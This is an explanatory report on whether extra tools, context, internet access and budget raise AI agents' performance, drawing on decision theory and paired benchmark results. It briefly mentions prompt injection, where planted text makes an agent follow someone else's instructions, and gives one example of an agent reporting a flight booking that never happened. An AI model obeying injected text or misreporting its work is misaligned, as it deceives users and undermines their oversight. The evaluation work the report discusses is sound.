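# Do AI agents become more capable with more tools, context and internet access, and how much access should they be given?

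## What does it mean to give an AI agent access, and why should it help?

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal over several steps, choosing an action, reading the result and choosing again. Unlike a plain chatbot, which returns text, an agent can search a mailbox, edit a file, run a program or place an order, if somebody has connected it to the mailbox, the file system or the shop. Whoever deploys the agent decides what to connect it to. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on how AI companies govern the systems they use internally, calls such decisions strategic, because an advanced system with more resources and fewer restrictions may do harder tasks and give its owner an advantage over competitors.

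The same access can raise an AI agent's success rate in one setting and lower it in another. Most people expect wider access to make an agent more capable, and decision theory has a respectable argument for this. Results vary in practice because the agents now in use don't meet that argument's assumptions about the decision-maker.

### One task, step by step

*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes agents as models that act for a user "by repeatedly calling tools in a loop". Its example is a request to find mentions of an event in recent emails, summarise what happened and save the summary to a file. This section uses a similar example, in which a user asks an agent to find the June invoice from a printing firm and email it to the accountant.

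On its own, a model can only read and write text, in units called tokens, which are on average somewhat shorter than an English word. The harness is the software around the model that offers it tools, runs its actions and returns the results. A tool is a function the model can call. The harness begins by sending the model the user's request and a list of tools, such as functions that search mail, open attachments and send mail. Each entry has the function's name, a short description and the inputs it takes.

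The model's first output is a tool call, a structured request to search the mail for the firm's name and the month. The harness runs the search and adds the result, say three messages, to the model's next input. The model calls the attachment function on each message and finds that two hold payment reminders and one holds the invoice. It then calls the sending function with the accountant's address and the right file. The harness sends the mail and returns a confirmation. The model writes that the job is done and makes no further call, which ends the loop.

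Success therefore depends on both the model and the harness. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide to testing, notes that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the two working together. (Anthropic treats "harness" and "scaffold" as synonyms, but Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) reports that usage is still unsettled.) Anthropic's guide also distinguishes the transcript of a run from its outcome. A flight-booking agent may report that it has booked a flight when the airline's database holds no reservation. Likewise, the invoice task succeeds only if the right file reaches the accountant.

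### Four kinds of access

An agent's access consists of its tools, its context, its internet connection and its budget.

Some tools extend an agent much more than others. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) examines 177,000 tools built for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data, and sorts them into perception, reasoning and action tools. The mail search is a perception tool, and the sending function is an action tool. An agent with only perception tools has little direct impact on the world, while general-purpose action tools, such as control of a mouse and a browser, widen the range of possible actions most.

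Context is everything the model can read at one step, up to a limit in tokens called the context window. Giving an agent context means giving it background material, such as a supplier list, or a skill, which is a folder of written instructions the agent can load for a class of tasks. If the printing firm bills under its parent company's name, a search for the firm will find nothing even though every tool works. A line in the supplier list linking the two names would fix this.

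An internet connection overlaps with tools, since web search is a tool, but it deserves separate treatment because it gives the agent access to material and services that nobody listed in advance. An agent that can run terminal commands on an isolated machine can process the files on that machine. With a connection, the same agent can also download software, log in to the printer's billing site or send the files elsewhere.

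An agent's budget is the tokens, steps, time and money it may use. If the harness stops the agent after three steps, it will not get as far as opening the third message.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of ways AI could endanger civilisation, notes that access leaves a model's parameters (the numbers fixed in training) unchanged, but a database can supply information missing from the model's training, and an outside service can carry out an operation the model could otherwise only describe. It adds that extra resources may also be irrelevant to the task or unreliable.

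### Ability, permission and the paired comparison

The invoice might never arrive because the model confused a reminder with an invoice, or because it found the right file but had no tool for sending mail. A test that records only success or failure scores both runs as zero, though they need different fixes. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) uses the term "affordances" for the resources and opportunities that a system gets from its surroundings, and distinguishes them from the system's own abilities. A system that could write and answer email competently can't use that ability without an email account.

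An agent may also have permissions it never uses, as when the invoice agent is allowed to delete messages but never deletes one. That permission is part of its privilege, meaning what it is permitted to read, change or send. It adds nothing to the agent's capability, meaning what the agent can accomplish with a stated set of access, so success rates alone will not reveal the extra privilege.

To learn what a particular kind of access contributes, an evaluator needs to run the same model on the same tasks with and without it. Comparing this year's agent with web search to last year's model without it mixes the effect of search with the effect of a newer model. A tool call in a transcript doesn't show that the tool helped, either. *With Tools or Because of Tools?* (Guo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that was asked what material a glove in a photograph of street food was made of.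 The agent wrote and ran a short program before answering, but the program only reloaded and displayed the original image, without cropping or enlarging it. A text-reasoning model with no tools answered correctly on its first try.

Guo and colleagues studied two open-source agents, DeepEyesV2 and Thyme, which write code to manipulate images while they reason. They ran each agent as released, ran it again with a prompt that forbade code, and trained a separate model on data from DeepEyesV2's source pool with no tool calls in it. Of the problems DeepEyesV2 solved with tools, 93.2% were also solved in at least one of the tool-free settings; for Thyme the figure was 96.0%. Even where a judge model had labelled the tool's output as new, correct and used in the answer, the tool-free version of the same agent also solved 59.7% of the cases for DeepEyesV2 and 79.4% for Thyme. Forbidding tools should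 lower the score of an agent trained to use them, because it is not used to working without them. This would make the tools look more useful than they are, so the small gain is more striking. However, both agents reason about images, and the results may not extend to tools such as a mailbox or a search engine, which provide facts that are not in the picture.

Paired comparisons also need to be repeated. Anthropic recommends several trials per task because a model's outputs vary between runs. If an agent solves a task half the time and tries it once under each of two identical set-ups, the second set-up will look better in a quarter of such pairs and worse in another quarter.

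### Why more access should help

The easier part of the theoretical case for access is that extra options can't hurt an ideal decision-maker, one who always picks the best option available. When the list of options grows, the previous best is still on it. If a tool for sending mail is useless for a task, the ideal decision-maker doesn't use it.

The harder half concerns information. Its best-known statement is a 1967 note by the statistician I. J. Good, "On the Principle of Total Evidence". *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) recounts the puzzle behind it, which the philosopher A. J. Ayer illustrated with a bet on a horse called Eclipse. The probability that Eclipse wins, given that the champion jockey rides, differs from the probability given that and much more about the race. Ayer was attacking the view that probability is a logical relation between a statement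 and some evidence. On that view, each probability is correct relative to its own evidence, and the puzzle is why a bettor should use the one based on more evidence.

Good's answer was that acting on more evidence has at least as high an expected utility, provided the evidence costs nothing. Let $P(H_i)$ be the probability of hypothesis $H_i$, and $u_{ij}$ the utility of act $A_j$ if that hypothesis is true. Before choosing, the decision-maker may make an observation with possible results $E_k$. Define

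$$f(j,k)=\sum_i P(H_i)\,P(E_k\mid H_i)\,u_{ij},$$

which is the part of act $A_j$'s expected utility that comes from the cases where the observation yields $E_k$. Someone who chooses at once must pick a single act for all results, and can expect $\max_j \sum_k f(j,k)$. Someone who looks first can pick a different act for each result, and can expect $\sum_k \max_j f(j,k)$. A sum of maxima is never smaller than the maximum of the sums, and the two are equal only when some one act is best whatever the observation shows. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, offer an analogy. Suppose a government wants its citizens' net incomes to add up to as much as possible. If it may choose the best tax regime separately for each State, it cannot do worse than if it must impose a single regime on them all.

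*I Don't Want to Think About it Now* (Halpern and Pass, 2011) gives an example of how much information can be worth. An investor can buy a bond worth 1 or a stock with an expected value of 2/3, so without more information they buy the bond. However, there is a 2/3 probability that the stock is worth 3. If the investor can find out before buying, they buy the stock in that case and the bond otherwise, which has an expected value of (2/3)·3 + (1/3)·1 = 7/3. The information is therefore worth 7/3 − 1 = 4/3.

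Before Good, Frank Ramsey proved a similar result in an unpublished note, Janina Hosiasson argued for the point in print in 1931, and L. J. Savage proved it independently in 1954. The same reasoning applies to all four kinds of access for AI agents. Context and searches supply observations, tools and connections supply both observations and possible actions, and a larger budget lets the agent observe more before it commits to an action. The benefit holds only in expectation. In Ahmed and Salow's example, a gambler who listens to a free racing tip may still be misled by it and lose.

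### Where real agents break the assumptions

Good's proof requires that looking be free, which Ahmed and Salow specify means that it takes no time, money or forgone opportunity. Looking is never free in that sense for a language model. The description of every available tool typically occupies part of the context at each step, whether or not the model calls the tool. *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (2026) expresses this as an inequality in which a tool brings a net benefit only when the gain on the task outweighs the burden of carrying its definition in the prompt. *The Tool Illusion* (2026) found that web agents generally used more tokens when tools were enabled, and that the agent with the largest library took extra steps to find, select and inspect tools.

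Adding a tool can worsen an agent's results as well as raise its cost. In *One Recipe, Many Harnesses* (2026), an automated loop repeatedly rewrote a coding agent's harness to improve its performance. With Haiku, a small Anthropic model, on C++ tasks, the loop raised the share of held-out problems solved from 11.1% to 22.2%. When the researchers installed a duplicate-code detector at the outset, a tool that seemed useful, the share fell from 11.1% to 9.3%. The traces showed that the tool took steps and attention away from the working habits that had produced the improvement. This result comes from one tool and one small model, so it may not generalize.

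An ideal decision-maker can only gain from an extra option because it can always ignore it, but a model may fail to do so. In *Are Tools All We Need?*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) isolated this effect by adding the parts of tool use one at a time. On school-level arithmetic problems padded with distracting text, GPT-4.1-mini, an older and smaller OpenAI model, scored 90.72% by reasoning in plain text. Its score fell to 86.76% when it had to use the format of tool calls with no tool present, and to 48.84% with the full calling procedure and a dummy calculator that returned nothing useful. A working calculator raised the score to 76.60%, still 14.12 points below plain reasoning. An ideal agent would have ignored the calculator and stayed near 91%. The size of what they call the "tool-use tax" depends heavily on the task. On questions that require combining facts from several passages,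 the same model's net loss was only 0.62 points. They tested no frontier models, and stronger models may lose less.

Information planted by an adversary can violate the theorem's conditions in a less obvious way. Good's decision-maker could read a forged invoice without expecting to lose by it, because he already has an estimate of how often invoices are forged and discounts accordingly. According to Ahmed and Salow, the economist John Geanakoplos showed in 1989 that the theorem fails when information is processed imperfectly, such as when a reader takes a signal at face value. Agents are prone to this error, most plainly under prompt injection, where text planted in material an agent reads is meant to make it follow someone else's instructions. The proof also requires that making the observation not affect the events on which success depends. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025)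 notes that the guarantee fails in strategic settings where this independence is missing. For example, if a fraudster starts sending forged invoices because an agent now reads the inbox, even an agent that reasons flawlessly can end up worse off for having access.

The theorem's guarantee applies to the expected utility of the agent that receives the information. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (2026), which proves a general version of the result, rephrases it as the claim that a Bayesian agent trusts a more informed version of itself. But a user who grants access is trusting a different agent. If that agent's goals diverge from the user's, an increase in its expected utility does not guarantee that the user benefits.

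### Gains minus losses

A simple account shows how these departures can reverse the expected gain. It is an illustration with invented numbers. Let $N$ be the number of tasks that the new access brings within reach, $g$ the share of those that the agent handles well, $S$ the number of tasks it solved before, and $l$ the share of those that it now loses. Then

$$\text{net change} = N g - S l.$$

Suppose an agent solves 40 of 100 tasks without access, and access brings 30 more within reach. If it handles 60% of the new tasks well ($g$) and loses 5% of the old ones ($l$), it gains 18 and loses 2, and ends with 56 solved. If, with the same access, it handles only 20% of the new tasks well and loses 20% of the old ones, it gains 6 and loses 8, and ends with 38. With these totals the agent breaks even when $l$ is three quarters of $g$, so when $g$ is 20%, access helps only if $l$ is below 15%.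 By Good's theorem, an ideal decision-maker can expect the gains from free information to be at least as large as the losses, but $l$ may still be above zero because the information can mislead it on a particular task.

Guo and colleagues measured counterparts of both terms in real agents. On the problems where DeepEyesV2 called a tool, tool use repaired a wrong answer in 9.3% of cases and broke a right one in 9.4%, compared with the same agent without tools. For Thyme the figures were 4.5% and 4.0%. DeepEyesV2 lost about 15% of the problems it could already solve and repaired about 24% of those it could not, and the two effects cancelled because it had more right answers to lose than wrong ones to repair. Thyme's results varied by task. On mathematical reasoning it repaired 22.0% and broke 3.3% (of only 123 problems), while on reading text in images it repaired 0.5% and broke 2.7%.

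The two terms can also change independently. *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026) tracked what it calls gross gain and gross harm while models trained with a tool for cropping and enlarging images. The harm fell steadily while the gain stagnated, so the models were mostly learning to avoid harm from the tool. Anthropic's guide recommends testing for gains with capability evaluations, built from tasks the agent still struggles with, and for harms with regression evaluations, built from tasks it used to handle, where the pass rate should be near 100%.

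The formula favors access in one respect, because it weighs every task equally even though sending an invoice to the wrong person is worse than not sending it. If new access makes no further tasks possible, $N$ is zero and only the loss remains. Performance alone is therefore a reason to follow least privilege, the security rule that a program or user should have only the permissions its task requires.

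## How much do tools add to what the same model can do?

Recent frontier models score 7 to 13 percentage points higher on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert questions, when they can search the web and run code. On some image tasks the gain is around 20 points. On one set of research mathematics problems it is half a point, and small models sometimes do worse with tools than without. The gain depends largely on why the model was failing without tools.

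### Expert questions

Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July, scored 56.3% on Humanity's Last Exam with reasoning alone and 64.7% with tools, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model. The exam covers dozens of subjects, and its questions are meant to be hard for specialists and hard to answer with a quick internet search. The tools were web search, a function for fetching web pages, code execution, and programmatic tool calling, which lets the model write code that calls its other tools. Both configurations had a cap of one million tokens, and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the answers. Anthropic blocked sites known to discuss the exam, to keep leaked answers from inflating the score with tools.

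The scores often quoted for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, are 56.8% without tools and 64.7% with them, and Anthropic's system card confirms both. This comparison isolates the effect of tools less well. The version with tools could use up to three million tokens, because the harness periodically compacted the context (replaced older material with a shorter version) so that the model could keep working. Anthropic lists that allowance only for the version with tools, so some of the 7.9-point gain may come from a larger token budget.

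The two cards together give seven pairs:

| Model | Without tools | With tools | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 56.3% | 64.7% | 8.4 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 56.5% | 63.9% | 7.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.8% | 57.9% | 8.1 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8% | 64.7% | 7.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40.0% | 53.1% | 13.1 |
| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | 39.8% | 52.1% | 12.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 44.4% | 51.4% | 7.0 |

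Anthropic took the last two rows from the developers' own reports or from public leaderboards, so those models may have been tested with different tools and limits from Anthropic's. It's safer to compare the two scores within a row than to compare gains between companies. Opus 5 scores higher without tools than Opus 4.6 does with them, so comparing those two scores would hide the gain from tools.

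The published figures for the newest models are less useful for measuring what tools add, because Anthropic's product page, *Claude Mythos 5.2*, lists scores on this exam only with tools. The scores are 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2, 67.7% for Claude Opus 5.5, 65.6% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 57.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Fable 5.2's 8.6-point lead over Fable 5.1 could come from knowing more or from searching better.

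### When reasoning nearly solves the task

ArxivMath tests research-level mathematics using problems with checkable final answers, which the evaluation group MathArena compiles each month from the abstracts of new papers. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 90.8% without tools and 91.3% with them on the June 2026 set of 49 problems. Anthropic ran each problem four times, so these scores correspond to 178 and 179 correct answers out of 196, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

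One reason is that Opus 5 failed only 18 attempts without tools, so even a perfect tool could have added at most 9.2 points.

Lack of room can't be the full explanation, though, because tools sometimes help a great deal on tasks that a model has nearly solved. CharXiv Reasoning is a test of questions about charts from scientific papers. Claude Mythos Preview scored 86.1% on it without tools, not far below Opus 5's score on ArxivMath, and 93.2% with them. A fair way to compare the two is to divide the gain by the points the model was missing:

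$$\text{share recovered}=\frac{\text{score with tools}-\text{score without tools}}{100-\text{score without tools}}.$$

On CharXiv Reasoning the share is 51%. On ArxivMath it is about one in eighteen, and on Humanity's Last Exam it is 19% for Opus 5. (The share is a net figure, so it hides any answers that the tools spoiled.)

The difference probably lies in the kind of mistake that remains. MathArena filters its problems to make them self-contained, so there is little for a model to look up. Code can check a calculation or try small cases, but a correct calculation doesn't help if the model has missed the key idea. On chart questions, the model more often fails because it misread a value or confused two lines, which it can fix by enlarging the picture. However, with only 18 failures on ArxivMath, the contrast could be somewhat smaller than it looks. If tools had corrected the same share of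 failures there as on Humanity's Last Exam, they would have added three or four correct attempts instead of one.

Running code can help a model solve the school competition mathematics problems it still gets wrong, but some models now get full marks without tools. *How GPT-5.2 stacks up against Gemini 3.0 and Claude Opus 4.5* (Buntz, 2025) compiles developers' own results on the 2025 AIME, an American contest whose answers are whole numbers. Gemini 3 Pro scored 95% without tools and 100% with code execution. GPT-5.2 scored 100% without tools, so tools could not have improved its result. Claude Opus 5 has since received full marks from human experts on a harder contest, the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, where Anthropic had it write proofs for all six problems with no harness or tools.

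### Reading pictures

In Anthropic's paired tests, tools produced the largest gains on image tasks. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview an image-cropping tool and a sandbox (an isolated environment for running code) with common image-analysis software installed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the answers, and Anthropic averaged the results over five runs.

In ScreenSpot-Pro, one of these tests, a model must locate a button or menu item in a high-resolution screenshot of professional software. The target occupies less than 0.1% of the screen on average. Mythos Preview found it 79.5% of the time without tools and 92.8% of the time with them. The task is much easier for a model that can crop and enlarge the likely region. Cropping and enlarging also helps on LAB-Bench FigQA, a set of questions about figures in biology papers.

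Newer models show the same pattern. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, the blogger thezvi relays scores with and without tools from the Fable 5.2 system card for two tests: Chartography, a chart-reading test, and BenchCAD 2.1, a computer-aided design test. Anthropic's product page also gives the same Chartography scores without tools.

| Test | Model | Without tools | With tools | Share recovered |
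|---|---|---|---|---|
| CharXiv Reasoning | Mythos Preview | 86.1% | 93.2% | 51% |
| LAB-Bench FigQA | Mythos Preview | 79.7% | 89.0% | 46% |
| ScreenSpot-Pro | Mythos Preview | 79.5% | 92.8% | 65% |
| Chartography | Opus 5.5 | 64% | 89% | 69% |
| Chartography | Fable 5.2 | 73% | 92% | 70% |
| BenchCAD 2.1 | Fable 5.2 | 75% | 83% | 32% |

These results seem to conflict with those of Guo and colleagues, who found almost no net gain from image tools. The tools may help more here because the Claude models are far stronger than the two agents in that study, and because tests such as ScreenSpot-Pro depend on details that are hard to see at normal size. Claude models may also have come to rely on image tools in training, and so do worse than they otherwise would when Anthropic tests them without the tools. Comparing them with a version trained without tools, like the one Guo and colleagues built,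 would distinguish between the two explanations.

A better model can also make up for missing tools. On BenchCAD 2.1, the best earlier Claude score was 49% without tools and 65% with them. Fable 5.2 scores 75% without tools. The gain from a tool on one generation of models may therefore be a poor predictor of the gain on the next.

### One general tool or many narrow ones

An agent can use a web browser to operate almost any online service, because most have a website. It can also be given narrow tools that each do one job, such as merging a change in a code repository. *TheMCPCompany* (Esfandiarpoor, Bach and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches in a simulated software company. Agents had to carry out office tasks in a code repository, a project tracker, a file store and a chat service. Scripts checked the results and gave partial credit for unfinished work.

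The comparison agent used a text-based browser. The researchers gave another agent hand-picked narrow tools that each task required. Across six models, the narrow tools raised the score by 13.79 points on average and cut the cost by $2.29 per task, or 54%. The browser costs more because, to merge a change, the agent has to load a page, read it, find the right link and repeat the process on the next page, with tokens billed each time. With a narrow tool, it sends one structured request.

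Part of the 13.79 points comes from the selection, however. An agent that receives exactly the functions it needs also receives a hint about how to solve the task. Esfandiarpoor and colleagues treat this condition as an upper bound, and they also tested a version in which the agent had to search for its own tools among more than 18,000. The advantage over the browser then fell to 5.39 points, although most of the saving remained, at $2.06 per task. GPT-5, the strongest model they highlight, did almost as well when it searched as when it received the right tools. (The next section takes up what large collections of tools do to an agent.)

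An agent with suitable tools can still fail to diagnose a problem. The researchers added tasks in Microsoft's Azure cloud service, some of which asked the agent to repair a broken application spread over several connected services. The most capable models failed almost completely on these repair tasks. They misidentified the fault, gave up on alternatives after one fix failed, or carried out only part of the solution.

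A terminal, in which an agent types commands and runs programs, is a general tool like a browser, but its output is text, and a single script can repeat an operation hundreds of times or pass one program's result to another. An agent that has to relabel 200 tickets might call a narrow tool 200 times or write one short loop in the terminal. The terminal also needs only one description in the context, whereas each narrow tool needs its own. TheMCPCompany found that narrow tools beat a text browser, but because of these differences, that result doesn't show whether they would beat a terminal.

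Results from 2026 suggest that a model can do a lot with only a terminal. FrontierBench is a set of 74 hard tasks in areas such as computational biology, physics simulation and formal proof. Anthropic ran it with mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness whose only tool is a command line. Claude Opus 5 scored 44.4% and Opus 4.8 scored 18.7%, so a better model more than doubled the score with no change in tools. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 37.5% in the same harness. It scored 34.4% when the evaluation project Harbor tested it separately in Codex, OpenAI's own coding harness. These results give no sign that the minimal harness held the model back. They don't show that it is better than Codex either, because the three-point gap amounts to about two tasks and the tests used different machines and perhaps different settings.

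Some failures in terminal tests are caused by faulty tasks or short time limits rather than a lack of tools. Claude Mythos Preview scored 82% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks. Its score rose to 92.1% when Anthropic used corrected versions of the tasks and raised the time limit to four hours.

It is harder to say whether one terminal can replace many narrow tools in an office. A command line is well suited to files, programs and calculations. An agent can use it to reach a chat service or an invoicing system only if that system accepts commands from outside programs and the agent has the right credentials. The agent must then work out how to phrase its requests, information that a narrow tool includes in its description. A direct test would give the same model the same office tasks and accounts, with only a terminal in one condition and only narrow tools in the other.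 It should also record what each set-up permits, since a terminal usually gives an agent much more privilege than a function for merging one change.

### How a tool lowers a score

In *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?*, Żywot, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave small open models web search, a Python interpreter and a file reader. The effect on Qwen3-8B, a model with eight billion parameters, depended on the task. The tools raised its score from 4.8% to 15.2% on GAIA, a test of general assistant tasks that call for tools, and from 4.0% to 10.5% on MuSiQue, where the answer requires linking facts from several documents. They lowered its score from 44.9% to 39.9% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

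The researchers attribute the fall to indiscriminate searching, which replaced correct knowledge from the model's training with whatever the search returned. This could happen because the test's writers chose questions that a web search doesn't readily answer (the G and P in its name stand for "Google-Proof"). A search will then tend to return pages that are related to the question but don't answer it. Suppose the model would have correctly given a substance's boiling point at low pressure, but it searches anyway, and the first page gives the boiling point at normal pressure. The page looks authoritative, and a weak model may copy the number without noticing that the conditions differ.

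Tools also lowered scores in three further paired comparisons on GPQA in Żywot and colleagues' results, which makes the five-point drop less likely to be chance. When Qwen3-8B reasoned step by step before answering, tools lowered its score from 50.0% to 45.5%. The larger Qwen3-32B fell from 53.5% to 47.0% without such reasoning and from 61.1% to 60.1% with it. The last drop is small enough to ignore, which fits the idea that a bad search result does less harm to a model that can weigh it against what it already knows.

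An empty search result can also mislead an agent. If the mail search misses the printing firm's June invoice because the invoice is under the parent company's name, an agent that takes the empty result as proof will report that there was no June invoice. Without the search tool, it could only have asked the user for more information, which would have been better. After an empty result, an agent should try another query or answer from existing knowledge and say so, but a model may instead treat the failed search as the end of the task.

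Running code can also mislead an agent, because the interpreter returns an exact result even when the program solves the wrong problem. If the model has confused a yearly interest rate with a monthly one, the output will be wrong despite being precise to many decimal places. Because the program ran without an error, the agent may take the number as confirmation that its approach was right.

One remedy is to have the model decide what it needs before it calls any tools. Żywot and colleagues also built a system in which a main model plans the work and passes each tool call to a helper. When the main model reasoned first, the average number of tool calls fell from 2.7 to 1.1. The system's score on GPQA rose from 42.4% to 58.6%, well above the 50.0% the same model scored when reasoning without tools. Fewer needless searches may explain some of that improvement, but the system also kept an organised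 record of intermediate results, and the comparison doesn't separate the two effects.

### Which tasks gain most

Tools help most when the model lacks information that it can't work out by reasoning, such as recent facts. Claude Opus 5's training data ends in May 2026, so it can only guess at a price or a court ruling from July unless someone gives it the text or a way to look it up. Tools also help with obscure facts. On BrowseComp, which tests finding hard-to-locate information on the web, Claude Mythos Preview scored 86.9% with search tools and 24.0% with no tools. Anthropic also switched off the model's extended reasoning for the run without tools, so search alone accounts for less than the full 63-point gap.

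Tools for exact computation help when a calculation is too long or too precise for the model to do reliably in text, such as measuring positions in an image or checking thousands of cases. They help little when the model can already do the calculation, and may even worsen its performance, as a calculator did for GPT-4.1-mini.

Working with attached files often requires a model to extract the right figures and then compute with them. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by thezvi, reports that Fable 5 scored 72.7% in Anthropic's internal harness on GDP.pdf, a set of 100 realistic requests about PDF documents. With Python tools it scored 87.6%, recovering more than half of the missing points. Python lets a model pull a table out of a long document and add up a column without retyping it.

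Tools add the most on tasks that require acting on a system, but the percentage gain is uninformative because a model can't do these tasks at all without them. It can explain how to merge a change or repair a server but can't do either, so it scores zero on a test that checks the final state of the repository or server. All of Mythos Preview's 82% on Terminal-Bench depends on having a terminal. For such tasks, it is more useful to compare one tool with another, and a much narrower tool than the one the agent has may be enough.

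## What happens as the number of tools grows?

An agent usually has many more tools than its task requires, because connecting it to a service adds every function the service offers. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* describes a set-up with 58 tools from only five services (a code host, a chat service and three monitoring systems). In most tests, accuracy falls as the number of tools grows. The effect ranges from no loss of accuracy to almost total failure, depending largely on the model and on how similar the tools are.

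### Four ways a longer list can hurt

In Anthropic's example, the descriptions of 58 tools fill about 55,000 tokens of context before any work begins. 11 tools for a chat service account for 21,000 of those tokens, so the number of tools only roughly indicates how much context they use. *Beyond Plain MCP* (2026) tested Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, with lists of 42, 200 and 2,000 tools. The descriptions of 200 tools took about 47,000 tokens per turn, and those of 2,000 tools overflowed the context window, so the agent could not run. *Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud* (2026) reports the same failure with 752 or more tools from Alibaba Cloud's own catalog.

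Long before that limit, the model has to choose between tools that look alike. *JTPRO* (Ghoshal, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent with two tools called get_all_countries and get_countries_list. The second was meant for investment questions, but the tools' descriptions overlapped, and the agent used the first for an investment question. Such clashes are likely when many developers write tools independently. Microsoft's *Tool-space interference in the MCP era* surveyed 1,470 MCP servers (programs that offer tools through the protocol) and found 775 tools whose names clashed. Of those servers, 32 had a tool called "search".

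An agent can also pick the right tool but give it the wrong arguments. *Learning to Rewrite Tool Descriptions for Reliable LLM-Agent Tool Use* (Guo, Dong et al., 2026) gives the example of a tool that looks up the year of a scientific work. An agent asked about Newton's law of gravitation entered "Law of Universal Gravitation" as the title, when the tool needed the title of the book, *Philosophiæ Naturalis Principia Mathematica*. This can happen with a single tool, but with more tools the agent has more input conventions to keep apart. If one calendar tool requires "2026-06-03" and another requires "3 June", the agent may send the right date in the wrong format.

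Finally, small error rates compound over a long task. If an agent makes the correct choice at each step with probability $p$, and errors are independent, the probability that a run of $n$ steps contains no error is

$$P(\text{no error})=p^{\,n}.$$

If an agent chooses the right tool 98% of the time, about 67% of its 20-step runs will contain no wrong choice ($0.98^{20}\approx 0.67$). At 99%, the figure would be about 82%. A longer tool list that lowers accuracy per step from 99% to 98% would therefore reduce the share of runs without a wrong choice by 15 percentage points.

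The 67% figure is not a forecast of the success rate, because real errors are not independent and do not always ruin the task. Suppose the agent never errs on half of its tasks and is 96% accurate per step on the other half. Its average accuracy is still 98%, but 72% of its runs are free of error because the mistakes are concentrated in fewer runs. When an error does occur, the agent can often read the error message and try again.

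### Tools that interfere with one another

Tools that work well separately can cause problems when combined, which Microsoft calls tool-space interference. Microsoft illustrates this with its Magentic-One system, which can already visit the code-hosting site GitHub in a browser and run version-control commands in a terminal. Adding GitHub's MCP tools gives it a third way to do the same work. If it switches to another branch (a parallel version of the code) in the browser, the terminal stays on the old one, and a later command may change the wrong version. Permission to use the MCP tools also doesn't log the system in to the website. Microsoft did not measure how often such conflicts occur.

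### Measurements of the loss

GitHub found that even 40 tools can be too many. Copilot Chat, its coding assistant in the VS Code editor, had about 40 built-in tools. In tests with GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on coding benchmarks including SWE-Lancer, the full set lowered the share of tasks the assistant resolved by 2 to 5 percentage points. With too many tools, the agent ignored explicit instructions, misused tools and made unnecessary calls.

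GitHub responded by cutting the default list to 13 core tools, mainly for reading and editing files, searching the code and using a terminal. It sorted the rest into four groups, including web tools and testing tools, which the model can open when it needs them. Hiding a tool this way does not remove the agent's permission to use it. In live use, the shorter list reduced the average time to a complete response by 400 milliseconds.

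GitHub also built a system that predicts from the user's request which tools the model will need and shows them to it in advance. In the preview edition of VS Code, 72% of tool calls went to a tool that was already visible, compared with 19% in the regular edition, which used the older method. Some of that difference may arise because people who install preview editions give Copilot different work. GitHub doesn't report task success rates from live use, so the evidence that a shorter list helps the model complete more tasks comes only from the benchmarks.

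*LongFuncEval* (Kate, Pedapati and colleagues, 2025) tested much longer lists. The researchers took 858 requests from an existing benchmark and hid the function each one needed among randomly chosen others. The lists ranged from about 49 tools (8,000 tokens) to 741 tools (120,000 tokens). The researchers also varied the needed function's position in the list. Performance fell by 7% to 85%, depending on the model and the set of requests. This range excludes Mistral Large, which invented function names when given the longest lists and scored zero in the worst case.

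On the simplest requests, GPT-4o scored 94% in its best condition and 76% in its worst, while Llama 3.1 70B ranged from 93% to 22%. Part of each gap comes from where the needed function appeared in the list. Llama, for example, tended to do worse when it came early in a long list. Kate and colleagues picked the other functions at random, so few resembled the right one. The results therefore probably reflect difficulty with long inputs more than confusion between similar tools.

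In *Scaling Enterprise Agent Routing*, Gillespie and Perry (2026) tested three models on a catalog in which many tools resemble one another. The catalog comes from a workplace assistant already in use and has 584 tools in 110 bundles, which the paper calls agents. Most bundles cover one service, and the catalog includes several email clients, project trackers and writing aids. The researchers gave the models between 51 and 584 tools and asked them to choose the right ones for a request. The models scored above 90% at every catalog size when the request named the tool, as in "send a Gmail", but did much worse when it didn't, as in "email the team about Monday's deadline".

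On those requests, GPT-5.4's recall, the share of suitable tools that it chose, fell from 55% to 37% as the catalog grew. Its precision, the share of its choices that were suitable, fell from 68% to 60%. Missing suitable tools was therefore a bigger problem than choosing unsuitable ones. Some of the missed tools would not matter to a user, because the average number of suitable tools per request doubled from 1.6 to 3.2, and someone who wants to send an email needs only one email client. At full size, 69% of requests still got at least one suitable tool. However, the larger number of suitable tools can't explain the drop in precision, which is evidence that the model got worse at telling suitable tools from unsuitable ones. A common mistake was to send a specific request to a general-purpose assistant, which accounted for 19% of GPT-5.4's choices at full size.

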